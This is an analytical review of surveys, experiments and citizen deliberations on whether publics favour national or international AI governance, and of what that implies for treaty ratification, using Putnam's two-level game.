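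Gallego and colleagues also report "considerable support" for global AI governance, somewhat higher among young and highly educated people. They measured support as the share of respondents who supported at least four of the six proposals they saw. The scale on their chart of this share ends at 50%, so the share was probably no more than about half in any group. This is a demanding test because a computer assembled the proposals at random. Someone who supported every agreement led by the UN or the EU, and no others, would on average support only 2.4 of the six. The slides also describe the rating scale in two ways, so it is hard to know what counted as support.

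### Why people want many members

A country that restricts only its own AI companies may lose business to countries that do not, while still facing the risks from foreign systems. Broad agreements partly avoid this problem, and people seem to favour them on other subjects too. Bechtel and Scheve's *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013) reports a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which climate agreements were more popular when they had more members. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, Nair and Peyton (2022) asked 1,751 Americans to choose between agreements on sharing COVID-19 vaccines. Raising the number of members from 20 to 170 made people about 11 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement.

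People might want many countries to join an agreement because they expect a broad agreement to work better, or because they think it is fair for everyone to contribute. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) tried to separate these motives by asking 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax in their own country. Support was 53% if the country acted alone and 59% if other major economies also introduced the tax.

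Other respondents also read what experts expected the tax to achieve. When experts expected it to prevent only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change, participation by other countries made almost no difference to support. When experts expected it to prevent most of them, participation raised support from 57% to 62%. Both groups had already been told how effective the tax was expected to be, so participation should not have mattered to either if people valued it only for making the policy more effective. Fairness may therefore explain part of the effect, and respondents did think that joint action would share the costs more fairly. But the size of the effect is disputed. Bechtel and colleagues cite several recent studies in which support for climate policy hardly depended on what other countries did.

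The number of members is a poor guide to how effective an AI agreement would be. The six countries in the experiment account for over 75% of global investment in AI development, according to Gallego and colleagues. A treaty with 160 members that left out the United States and China might achieve less than one with 40 members that included both. The proposals gave only the number of members, so many respondents may have assumed that the larger agreements included all the important countries. If they did, an agreement among the 40 leading AI producers could be more popular than the experiment suggests.

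### Leadership and enforcement

The preference for UN leadership fits the low trust in the United States and China as AI regulators that Pew Research Center found in many countries. It is more surprising in the two AI powers, where Li found that people trusted their own government most to lead global AI governance. But they may doubt that other countries would sign an agreement their government wrote. The experiment also asked only who would lead the writing of the agreement, so someone could want the UN to draft a treaty and their own government to apply it.

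The preference for enforcement is harder to interpret. "Domestic enforcement" presumably means that each country polices itself, much as the EU plans to apply the Council of Europe's convention through its own AI Act. "Global enforcement" could range from a committee that reads government reports to an agency with inspectors. Sargent and colleagues describe an ambitious version, in which an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the sites where companies train AI models, and require technical reports from systems in use. People who like the idea of global enforcement might not want foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres.

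In the climate experiment, Bechtel and Scheve also found that support was higher when an agreement included a small sanction for countries that missed their targets. The AI experiment varied who would enforce an agreement but not what would happen to a country that broke it, so it cannot show whether people would accept penalties for breaking AI rules.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is led by the UN and has broad participation, but it makes no enforceable rules. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but its only ratification so far covers the EU's 27 members, fewer than the 40 in the smallest agreement in the experiment.

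### Why agreements on data did best

Gallego and colleagues also asked respondents how much seven AI risks concerned them and which three worried them most. People most often named autonomous weapons and job displacement as their top concern, yet in the experiment they preferred agreements on user data. The researchers do not settle why, but they suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy than for other problems.

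People may have good reasons for thinking so. Data protection laws already exist, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has made American technology firms comply with European rules. Job losses, by contrast, may seem like a matter for national governments, which can retrain workers or share the wealth from AI without a treaty. In a 2026 American survey by Fathom, 84% supported retraining programmes and 71% supported a public fund to share that wealth.

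Doubts about effectiveness less obviously explain the result for weapons, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. Their finding is compatible with a preference for data agreements, because they compared two levels of governance for the same subject, while Gallego and colleagues compared subjects at the same level. A person might think that only an international agreement could control autonomous weapons and still doubt that the major powers would obey it.

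Researchers could test this explanation with the existing data. If people doubt that countries would comply with a weapons agreement, enforcement should matter more to them in an agreement on weapons than in one on user data.

The puzzle may also come from how the researchers counted people's concerns. The scale of their chart ends at 20%, so even the most common top concern probably came first for only about a fifth of respondents. A subject that few people put first can still win most contests if many put it second. Suppose that 100 people rank three subjects as follows:

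- 40 people put weapons first, data second and jobs third.
- 35 people put jobs first, data second and weapons third.
- 25 people put data first.

In this example, data is the least common top concern. But if people choose between agreements by these rankings, they prefer a data agreement to a weapons agreement by 60 to 40 and to a jobs agreement by 65 to 35, even if nobody believes that data rules are more effective. Gallego and colleagues asked respondents to name three concerns in order, so they could check how often privacy came second or third.

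### Support for a world government

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, asked about a world government, a much more powerful institution than an AI treaty would create. Between 2017 and 2021, they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of the proposal and rated it on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

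The basic version mentioned only a world government. Another described it as democratic, with elections or other ways for people worldwide to take part. A third gave it "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth combined the second and third.

| World government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
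|---|---|---|
| No further description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

With countries weighted equally, a short description turned a narrow majority against the idea into a large majority for it. The population-weighted figures mostly reflect opinion in India and China, which have about two-thirds of the 17 countries' population. Ghassim and Pauli also tested versions that mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. Support for these versions ranged from 64% to 74%, but that round of the survey covered only ten countries and did not include the United States, Russia or Argentina, where support for the combined version was lowest.

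The United States was the only country where a majority rejected every version. Support there was 30% for a world government with no further description and 45% for the combined version. These figures leave out the almost one-third of American respondents who skipped the question, compared with 1% or fewer in most other countries. Support was generally higher in countries that were poorer, less free, less powerful or more populous. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in powerful countries may fear losing their privileged position, which resembles one explanation for why Americans and Chinese people are less keen than others on international AI rules.

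But support for a world government does not reliably predict whether people would choose international AI rules over national ones. About 71% of Chinese respondents supported the combined version of a world government in 2019, far more than in the United States, yet China was the only country that preferred national rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's AI experiment. Part of the reason may be that the world government study asked people to rate a proposal, while the AI experiment made them choose between options.

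None of the versions mentioned AI, and the surveys ended the year before ChatGPT appeared, so respondents who supported a world government for "global issues" were probably not thinking about AI. Still, the experiment suggests that people judge an international body more favourably when they know how citizens could control it and which powers it would lack. An AI agency with elected oversight and a narrow remit might benefit in the same way, but this remains to be tested. In the six-country AI experiment, agreements on user data received more support than agreements on AI risks in general, which only hints that a narrow remit helps.

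### What happens when joining has a cost

Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Gallego and colleagues asked respondents in their experiments to weigh a global agreement with strong enforcement against drawbacks such as higher prices or longer waits for new products.

Cost strongly affected support in the experiments on vaccines and climate. Nair and Peyton found that Americans were 7 points less likely to choose a vaccine agreement that cost each household $5 instead of $1, and 18 points less likely to choose one that cost $20. If the effects add up, raising membership from 20 to 170 countries would more than offset the effect of the $5 cost (a net gain of 4 points) but not the $20 cost (a net loss of 7 points). Even $20 per household would have raised only about $2.4 billion of the estimated $50 billion needed to vaccinate 70% of the world's population.

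Support for climate policy is similarly sensitive to cost, though the amounts are much higher. In a second experiment by Bechtel and colleagues, which included the United States, people were 17 points less likely to choose a policy with high household costs ($213 a month for Americans) than one with low costs ($53). Higher costs in other countries also reduced support, by about a third as much. We would not expect this if people simply wanted foreigners to pay for a shared benefit. The researchers suggest that people may expect pressure to match what other countries spend, or may care about the people who would have to pay.

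Good design can partly offset the effect of cost on support. Bechtel and Scheve found that people preferred climate agreements that shared costs fairly, and Nair and Peyton found that support rose about 7 points when rich countries paid more than poor ones instead of paying for everything. But in the United States, changes to a climate agreement raised support only from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority. According to the researchers' HuffPost article, *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?*, whether better design can win over a majority also depends on how much support there is to begin with.

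However, even a costly agreement can be popular. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) found strong majority support in 20 countries for a global carbon price that would fund equal cash payments to people everywhere. About three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, although it would cost their countries money.

The costs of an AI agreement would be harder to express as an amount per household. They could include delayed products, higher prices, taxes to pay for inspections, or the loss of a commercial or military lead. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested how arguments about costs, the risks of AI, and alternatives to government regulation affected support for AI regulation in the same six countries in 2024. In most areas of AI policy, arguments about costs reduced support the most. The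 study was about government regulation in general, but there is no obvious reason people would ignore costs when the rules are international.

Fathom's survey comes closest to measuring what people would give up for an AI agreement, in this case national control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47% of the 2,036 respondents supported international cooperation, but only 34% did when it would require the United States to give up control. By contrast, according to Fathom, support for holding companies accountable barely changed when the question mentioned legal liability, and 87% still considered it important.

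The 34% may leave out people who would not endorse giving up control but would still prefer it to having no coordination. When Fathom made people choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, coordination won by 49% to 41%. Axios and Fathom also didn't mention anything the United States would get in return, such as China accepting the same limits. People were more willing to pay for climate policy when other countries contributed, and Americans might likewise be more willing to share control over AI if other countries contributed.

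## What people conclude after information and discussion

In a deliberation, people receive information and discuss a question before giving their views. Deliberations on AI add only a little to what surveys show about the preferred level of governance. In two exercises covering dozens of countries, roughly three-quarters of participants in each wanted AI handled globally or through international coordination. The organizers published no earlier answers from the same people, so these results don't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind. A panel of 60 Belgians also called for global agreements and explained why.

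### How a deliberation works

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how the lab applied it in October 2023, in a forum with the technology company Meta on how AI chatbots should behave:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third of them were interested in taking part. The lab invited 3,974 of these people and assigned another 1,502 to a control group, which would answer questionnaires without discussing anything.
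2. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
3. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude.
4. Each group agreed on questions, which experts with competing views answered in front of everyone.
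5. In the end, 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group completed a second questionnaire.

The control group matters because opinions can change without discussion. If support for a proposal rose from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, the forum would account for only seven of the ten points.

Other organizers choose participants by lottery and ask them to write a joint text. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, describes a panel whose organizers mailed 16,200 invitations to randomly selected addresses. They received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people from these, balancing traits such as age, region and social background. The panel met for three weekends, questioned experts and voted on messages its members had written together.

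Since most people know of no AI rules in their country, their survey answers may be first reactions that information could change. During the 2023 forum, the share of Germans with no opinion on whether informational chatbots should give predictable answers fell from 14% to 3%. American support for making chatbots identify themselves in every reply fell from 34% to 19%. Opinions about the level of governance might change just as easily, but the direction is hard to guess. Learning how difficult treaties are to enforce could make national rules more attractive, while learning how few countries have leading AI companies could make them less so.

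### A dialogue in 70 countries

The largest deliberation to ask about the preferred level of AI governance was "We, the Internet", which Missions Publiques, an agency for citizen participation, organized in October 2020. According to Participedia, an online database of such projects, about 5,500 people in some 70 countries took part. In each session, participants watched a video that presented contrasting views, then had a group discussion and filled in individual questionnaires. Local partners found participants through social media, letters sent at random or recruiters on the street.

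Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future* reports the preliminary result that 72% of participants thought decisions about AI should be made at the global level, compared with 66% for internet governance and 64% for internet access. Participants placed decisions about data and disinformation more at the regional and national levels.

The summary only paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether people could choose several levels. If they could, the 72% is similar to the 76% who endorsed international law in the Melbourne and KPMG survey. If they had to choose one, it suggests a far stronger preference than the roughly 53% in Lundgren and Tallberg's forced-choice question.

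It is also unclear what participants wanted to happen at the global level. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020), a transcript of the session where Missions Publiques presented the results, the moderator describes strong support for "a global discussion" on AI. Participants could have supported such a discussion and still wanted each country to write its own law.

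*The Global Citizens' Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse* (Missions Publiques, 2023) reports that participants felt unable to have an informed discussion about AI and thought companies and governments had the same problem. One of their two main recommendations on AI was therefore to hold more dialogues. The other was that AI governance should leave nobody out and should involve citizens, which could apply at any level. The dialogue also took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the 72% is weak evidence of what informed people would think today.

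The participants were unusually young, with 39% under 25, and Participedia reports that 38% were students or pupils. But their youth cannot fully explain why 72% chose the global level. Even if everyone under 25 chose it, about 54% of the older participants must have done so too: (72 − 39) / 61 = 0.54.

### The Global Dialogues pilot

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, began its Global Dialogues in 2024 with a pilot of 1,200 people in 68 countries. It worked with Remesh and the survey platform Prolific, and asked forty questions in eight languages. Its review of the year, *2024*, reports that more than 75% preferred international coordination to "national fracturing" in AI governance.

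If participants saw that phrase, it probably influenced their answers, since few people would choose fracturing. Lundgren and Tallberg worded their national option more neutrally. A person who wants each country to have its own AI law, and governments to keep those laws compatible, might choose coordination when the alternative is called fracturing, but choose national rules under Lundgren and Tallberg's wording.

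More than 75% would also give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. This may help explain the preference for coordination. The review quotes one participant who feared that a government with full control over AI would restrict people's freedom. That fear is a reason to want several countries involved, but also to be wary of a powerful global regulator.

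The pilot was closer to a survey than a deliberation. The review describes scenarios that helped people think through trade-offs, but mentions no briefing, expert session or group discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project presents the pilot as a much cheaper alternative to in-person deliberative polls, which it says cost $1 million to $2 million.

### Why the Belgian panel wanted global agreements

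The Belgian panel involved only one country, but its reasoning is the most detailed. Members thought that European rules alone would not stop major powers from developing AI in ways that conflict with European values. They wanted global agreements in three areas:

- ethics, including basic rules for AI in armed conflict
- the effects of AI on the climate
- social justice, so that the digital divide does not grow

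The panel wanted the EU to take the lead, and suggested that willing countries could begin with a voluntary agreement that others join later, as happened with landmines. But people in the experiment by Gallego and colleagues preferred agreements with many members. The two findings are compatible if people want broad membership eventually but would accept a smaller start. The panel also recognised that global rules could slow AI development in Europe to the advantage of other powers.

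Members approved all nine of the panel's messages almost unanimously. The report describes abstentions or objections on three of them, but none on the message about global agreements.

The organizers measured members' trust before and after the panel, but not their preferred level of governance. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, while trust in the European institutions went from 3.5 to 3.4. The request for EU leadership therefore does not seem to reflect growing trust in the EU. Members trusted the European institutions more than the Belgian federal government from the start (3.5 compared with 2.9), so they may have arrived already preferring European action.

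### What participants left to national and local bodies

Deliberations produced much less about which powers national and local bodies should keep. In the 2020 dialogue, participants were most inclined to leave the issues of data and disinformation to regional and national bodies. But the organizer of the Italian discussion on data told the Internet Governance Forum that legislation was needed beyond national borders, at least at the regional level. The preference for lower levels does not seem to reflect great confidence in national governments, which ranked below regional organizations, ordinary citizens and researchers when participants said who should have more power in policymaking.

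The Belgian panel wanted information and training on AI to be available locally, in places such as community centres, youth organisations and retirement homes. Under this proposal, local bodies would help people live with AI but would not regulate it. The panel also thought that national governments shared responsibility with the EU for dealing with deepfakes, and it wanted EU countries to harmonise their tax rules so that they would not compete for investment.

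In a paper on AI localism, DemocracyNext argues that global public engagement is often of limited use because global institutions issue non-binding principles they cannot enforce. This supports consulting people locally, but it doesn't show that they want local rules.

### Deliberations on other questions

Several well-designed deliberations did not address the level of governance. Participants in the 2023 forum discussed whether chatbots should draw on global or national sources of information, but not who should regulate them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a later forum in which nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should interact with users. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should be used, according to the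 lab's *People Shaping AI*.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an American deliberation on Colorado's AI law in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists topics such as AI in the workplace, health care and housing, but not whether the states or Congress should make the rules.

No global citizens' assembly on AI seems to have met yet. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* lists an independent assembly as one of five options for involving people worldwide. The existing Global Citizens' Assembly deals with climate and food, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

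### Who sets the agenda

Organizers can influence the outcome through the options and experts they choose. To limit this, Stanford has outsiders check the briefing materials and lets participants write the questions for the experts. But in 2023, the advisory committee that checked the materials also provided many of the experts, so the materials and the experts could have overlooked the same issues.

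The Belgian organizers gave participants more freedom. Members chose the themes, experts responded to their points, and an oversight committee followed the process. But the organizers asked, as part of Belgium's EU presidency, what European players should focus on over the next five years. That made the panel likely to give the EU a leading role, whatever its members thought of the alternatives.

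Sponsors can also decide which questions people get to discuss. Meta selected the four countries in the 2023 forum, and joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in the 2025 forum on AI agents. The Stanford lab points out that academics and non-profit organizations checked the 2025 materials for balance and accuracy. This is a good safeguard against slanted briefings, but it doesn't affect the choice of subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes such consultation as a way for companies to learn what people expect of the technology. Companies can act on advice about their products, but they have less reason to ask the public which governments should regulate them.

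The advisory board for the 2020 dialogue, which included Google, Facebook, the German Foreign Office, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, helped choose the topics and fund the project. Missions Publiques' *We, the Internet* presents this mixture as a strength because it brought together the main players in the field. The mixture probably prevented any one company from controlling the agenda. But international organizations may welcome the conclusion that AI needs global governance, so a varied group of sponsors is not necessarily neutral about the level at which AI should be governed.

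### Who takes part

Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum took part in it, and 7.2% of the Belgian invitations received a positive reply. The forum's participants were probably more interested in AI than most people, since about 60% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues argue that their participants were highly representative and that their weighted results apply to each country's population, but the weights do not correct for interest in AI.

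Everyone in the control group had also volunteered to take part, so comparing participants with that group can show how discussion affected the volunteers, but not how people who declined would have responded.

National groups are also often small. Digital Watch's *Global citizens' debate on the future of internet* (2019) reports that "We, the Internet" invited around 100 people per country. The final figures average about 79 per country, and the Global Dialogues pilot had about 18. Even with random samples, a national result of 75% would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points with 79 people and 20 points with 18. Missions Publiques told the Internet Governance Forum that its results were not an opinion poll. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union likewise warns that its figures on attitudes apply only to the panel's members.

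The Stanford design could provide much better evidence on which level of governance people prefer if researchers asked participants and a control group to choose between national and international AI rules before and after the discussions. They could then ask which rules should be the same everywhere. Missions Publiques drafted a similar question about which measures should apply globally and which should suit local conditions, for a later round of its dialogue planned for about 70 countries.

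## What public opinion implies for international AI agreements

Public opinion puts little pressure on governments to make international AI agreements, though it is probably not the main obstacle to them. The pressure is especially weak in the United States and China, where the public does not lean towards international rules. Many agreements would achieve little without these two countries. In November 2026, a small group of governments signed a voluntary declaration on AI safety, and a UN conference agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons that may never become binding.

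### An argument for optimism

The survey results invite an optimistic argument:

1. People in most countries favour international rules for AI.
2. Governments respond to what their publics want.
3. Therefore, international AI agreements are more feasible than they look.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. An agreement needs the governments of the countries that build the most advanced AI, so the premises have to hold in those countries. High average support across 47 countries cannot make up for a reluctant US or Chinese government. The phrase "than they look" is also justified only if diplomats underestimate public support. If they already know about it, another poll gives them no reason to change their forecasts. Governments could also follow public opinion and still fail to agree, because each public may want rules that mainly restrict other countries.

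Most people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey approved of international law on AI, and few objected. But when Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between international and national rules, they chose the international ones only about 53% of the time. In Fathom's survey, Americans' support for cooperation fell when it meant giving up control. These findings are enough to argue that most publics would not stop an agreement. We would need evidence that people care enough to reward or punish politicians over the issue before arguing that publics will push governments into one.

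### How opinion can affect a treaty

Voters can elect a party that promises to negotiate AI rules. But they choose between whole programmes, so a party can win with a popular economic policy despite an unpopular position on AI.

Many governments need their legislature's approval to ratify a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, so a minority can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls found that a large majority of Americans supported it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement instead, but a successor can usually abandon it easily.

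Opinion can also affect whether a country keeps its promises. A government may lose votes for breaking a popular treaty or come under pressure to leave an unpopular one. Support could fall after ratification if people blame the treaty for higher prices or delayed products.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each needs approval at home from legislators, parties, interest groups and sometimes voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

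A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it can weaken a negotiator because the other side knows she could get a worse deal approved. A negotiator with a difficult legislature can refuse concessions more credibly. Putnam also distinguished between governments that choose to break a deal and governments that want to keep it but cannot get it ratified. Public opinion is most directly relevant to ratification.

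### A two-country example

Suppose two countries are negotiating how many times a year international inspectors may visit the data centres where companies train advanced AI. Country A is home to the leading companies and wants few inspections. Country B imports most of its AI and wants ten. B's parliament would consider a treaty with fewer than four useless and reject it.

Country A's senate has 100 members, and a treaty needs 67 votes:

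- 55 senators would accept up to ten inspections.
- 15 senators would accept up to six.
- 30 senators would accept none.

A treaty with six inspections or fewer would get 70 votes, while one with seven to ten would get only 55. The negotiators can therefore agree on four, five or six. B would like more, but A's negotiator can truthfully reply that her senate would reject a treaty with more than six. If A's senate needed only a simple majority, even a treaty with ten inspections would pass.

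Changes in public opinion could have very different effects:

- If voters who already support the 55 most willing senators become more enthusiastic, nothing changes.
- If 12 of the 15 senators in the middle respond to their voters and accept up to ten inspections, 67 senators would vote for ten, and the possible range grows to between four and ten.
- If four of those 15 senators decide to reject all inspections, even the mildest treaty gets only 66 votes and fails.
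- If people in B become so worried about AI that their parliament insists on at least seven inspections, the overlap disappears.

In the last case, stronger public support for strict international rules makes an agreement impossible. National poll averages usually cannot show which case applies, because the effect of a change in opinion depends on whose voters changed their minds and what terms they would accept.

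### Support for international cooperation in general

Several large polls have covered cooperation between countries without focusing on AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports on a survey of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, which the research company Focaldata conducted in August and September 2025. In the survey, 58% of respondents trusted the UN, and 55% wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if this meant compromising on some national interests.

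As with AI, support looked weaker when people had to choose. In another question, 46% said their country should pursue its own interests even when others disagree, and 44% preferred to compromise. Only 28% called cooperation essential for global stability and prosperity, while 37% considered it important but did not want it to override national interests.

Support was also higher among people who thought cooperation served their household's interests. Of these, 66% supported it even at some loss to their country, compared with 42% or 43% of everyone else. Part of this gap may reflect general optimism, since people who were hopeful about their country's economy were also more supportive than pessimists (66% compared with 48%).

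About three-quarters of respondents said they would support cooperation if it were shown to solve problems, and around 60% said they would if it cost less. People may be poor at predicting their own reactions, and it is hard to object to cooperation that has been shown to work. Still, the results suggest a difficulty for AI safety agreements, because much of their benefit would come from preventing accidents and attacks, which governments cannot easily show to voters.

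The Rockefeller report contains no results on AI. Its closest item is "cybersecurity and digital governance", on which 88% of respondents called international cooperation important. But between 80% and 93% said the same about each of the 17 issues, so the 88% is weak evidence of particular support for cooperation on digital policy.

The poll is more informative when compared with Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Support for cooperation at some national cost was 81% in India, 70% in South Africa, 64% in Brazil, 55% in Germany and 52% in the United Kingdom. These countries rank in the same order on preference for international AI rules, except that India and South Africa swap places. The United States and China are exceptions, because their publics were more willing to cooperate in general (61% and 68%) than the Germans or the British, yet were the only two that did not prefer international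 AI rules. Seven countries are too few to establish a pattern, but Americans and Chinese people do not seem to dislike cooperation as such, and their reservations may have more to do with AI or with each other.

Support for cooperation may also be growing. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports on an annual Ipsos survey, which reached 22,029 people in 31 countries between February and April 2026. Respondents rated three statements: that they feel more like a citizen of the world than of their country, that their taxes should help solve global problems, and that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems. Agreement with each statement rose by six or seven points from 2025, and nearly two-thirds of respondents now agreed that international bodies should have this right. Agreement with all three statements rose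 in 24 countries.

Ipsos questioned only about 500 people in many of these countries, so a rise of this size in any one of them could be due to chance, but similar changes in 24 countries are much less likely to be. The worldwide averages are less reliable, because Global Nation gives each middle-income country more than five times the weight of a high-income one, and most of the middle-income samples are more urban and connected than their countries' populations.

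Global Nation, which campaigns for international cooperation, attributes the rise in support for cooperation partly to a backlash against American foreign policy, though the survey did not test this explanation. If this explanation is correct, support could fall again when the news changes, long before countries finish negotiating a treaty. China was one of the few countries where agreement with at least one statement fell.

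None of the three statements mentions AI. The example in the enforcement statement is environmental pollution, and people who would let an international body act against a polluting factory might not want it to inspect an AI company.

Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) reports a survey of 35,339 people, conducted between 21 July and 5 August 2026 in the same 34 countries as the Rockefeller poll. It presents the study as research on the principles that could underpin cooperation and does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that people want AI agreements in particular. Because Focaldata has now polled the same countries two years running, adding one AI question to a future round would be a cheap way to compare support for AI agreements with support for cooperation in general.

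### Whether AI matters enough to voters

The second premise, that governments respond to their publics, is most plausible for salient issues, meaning those that affect how people judge politicians or vote. AI is no longer obscure. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that in a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

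But people can worry about AI without caring who makes the rules. Public First's respondents most often feared job losses, losing control of advanced AI, and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. A government can respond to much of this with national laws. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the purpose of AI rules mattered about four times as much as whether they were national or international. A government might therefore respond to its public, as the second premise says, and satisfy most worried voters with a strict national safety law instead of an international agreement.

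The poll also asked about people's concerns for the next five years, not how they would vote. Someone can rank AI among their greatest worries and still choose a party because of taxes or health care. Even voters who care about AI rarely get to choose between candidates who differ only on an AI treaty.

Low salience does not always make agreements harder, because when few people follow an issue, governments can sign a treaty that imposes no obvious burdens without much risk of losing votes. Political scientists call this a permissive consensus. V. O. Key introduced the term in 1961, and others later applied it to the public's passive acceptance of early European integration. Under such a consensus, leaders can also refuse to sign without losing votes.

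Another objection to the second premise is that leaders shape opinion as well as follow it. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. President Trump has said that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Republicans may have taken this view from him, or he may be expressing what they already thought, and one survey cannot show which.

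Changes in trust are somewhat better evidence that people take cues from politics. Republicans became more confident in the government to regulate AI after Trump returned to office, while Democrats became less confident. If views of a treaty changed in the same way, polls taken before a national debate would poorly predict support afterwards. Trump could probably turn many Republicans against an AI agreement by attacking it, and he might win some over by negotiating one himself.

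In autocracies, the public has fewer ways to influence policy because people cannot vote the government out, and the state can restrict criticism and shape what they learn about a treaty. Public opinion can still matter if the government worries about unrest or about looking weak towards a rival, but majority support for international rules puts less pressure on it than on a government that faces competitive elections. However, an autocratic government can usually ratify a treaty without fearing defeat in its legislature. Its win-set depends more on officials, the armed forces and powerful companies, whose views public polls do not measure.

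### What Americans and others think about the AI race

Public First asked who was ahead in AI capability and innovation. In 11 of the 15 countries, more people named China than the United States. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself, according to Futurism. Public First did not poll in China.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) gives the figure as at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France, so in some places this may have been only the most common answer rather than a majority view.

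The American results conflict with Pew's. In the Public First poll, 51% of Americans put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. In Pew's survey, from the same month the Public First results appeared, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced and 36% thought China was. Pew let people answer that the two were about equal, which 18% did, and another 33% were not sure. These options could explain why fewer people chose the United States, but not why so many more people chose China than the United States.

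Pew's randomly recruited panel is probably more representative. The large difference also suggests that many Americans have no firm view of who is winning. Their answers may depend on whether a question makes them think of the best-known chatbots or the latest news from China.

People's beliefs about which country is ahead in AI could affect which international agreements they accept, but these beliefs don't lead clearly to support or opposition. An American who thinks the United States is ahead might welcome a treaty that slows every country down, because it would preserve the lead, or reject it because the leader has the most to lose. An American who thinks China is ahead might want a treaty that restrains China, or oppose any slowdown until the United States has caught up.

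A September 2026 Politico poll comes closer to measuring the trade-off. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritized staying ahead of other countries. But a treaty that also slowed China would not require Americans to fall behind, so some people who oppose a unilateral slowdown might accept a mutual limit if they believed China would keep to it.

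The poll results suggest a reason for people in other countries to want China in any agreement. Public First's respondents considered American models more trustworthy than Chinese ones. Chen reports net trust (the share who trust a country's models minus the share who distrust them) of +16 for the United States and −8 for China. People who think China has the most capable AI, but trust it less, may see little point in an agreement that leaves China out.

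More than three-quarters of respondents also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web. People who hold this view can still support international rules, but they might resist a treaty that required governments or companies to share data across borders.

### Whether the American and Chinese publics would accept an agreement

The first premise of the optimistic argument does not hold in the two countries where it matters most. If both governments did exactly what their publics prefer, neither would have a reason to choose international rules over national ones.

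Neither the American nor the Chinese public rejects international rules. Americans were indifferent to the level of governance, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules without opposing international ones. In the Rockefeller poll, majorities in both countries accepted cooperation even if it meant compromising some national interests. In Putnam's terms, ordinary people in both countries seem to leave room for an agreement, so their leaders would not have to persuade a hostile public first.

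This reply convincingly answers the claim that voters would never allow an AI treaty, but it is a weaker reason to expect one. If the public would accept either outcome, public opinion gives leaders no incentive to spend time and political capital on negotiations. Trump can reject international control of AI, or change his mind and support it, without going against a clear public preference.

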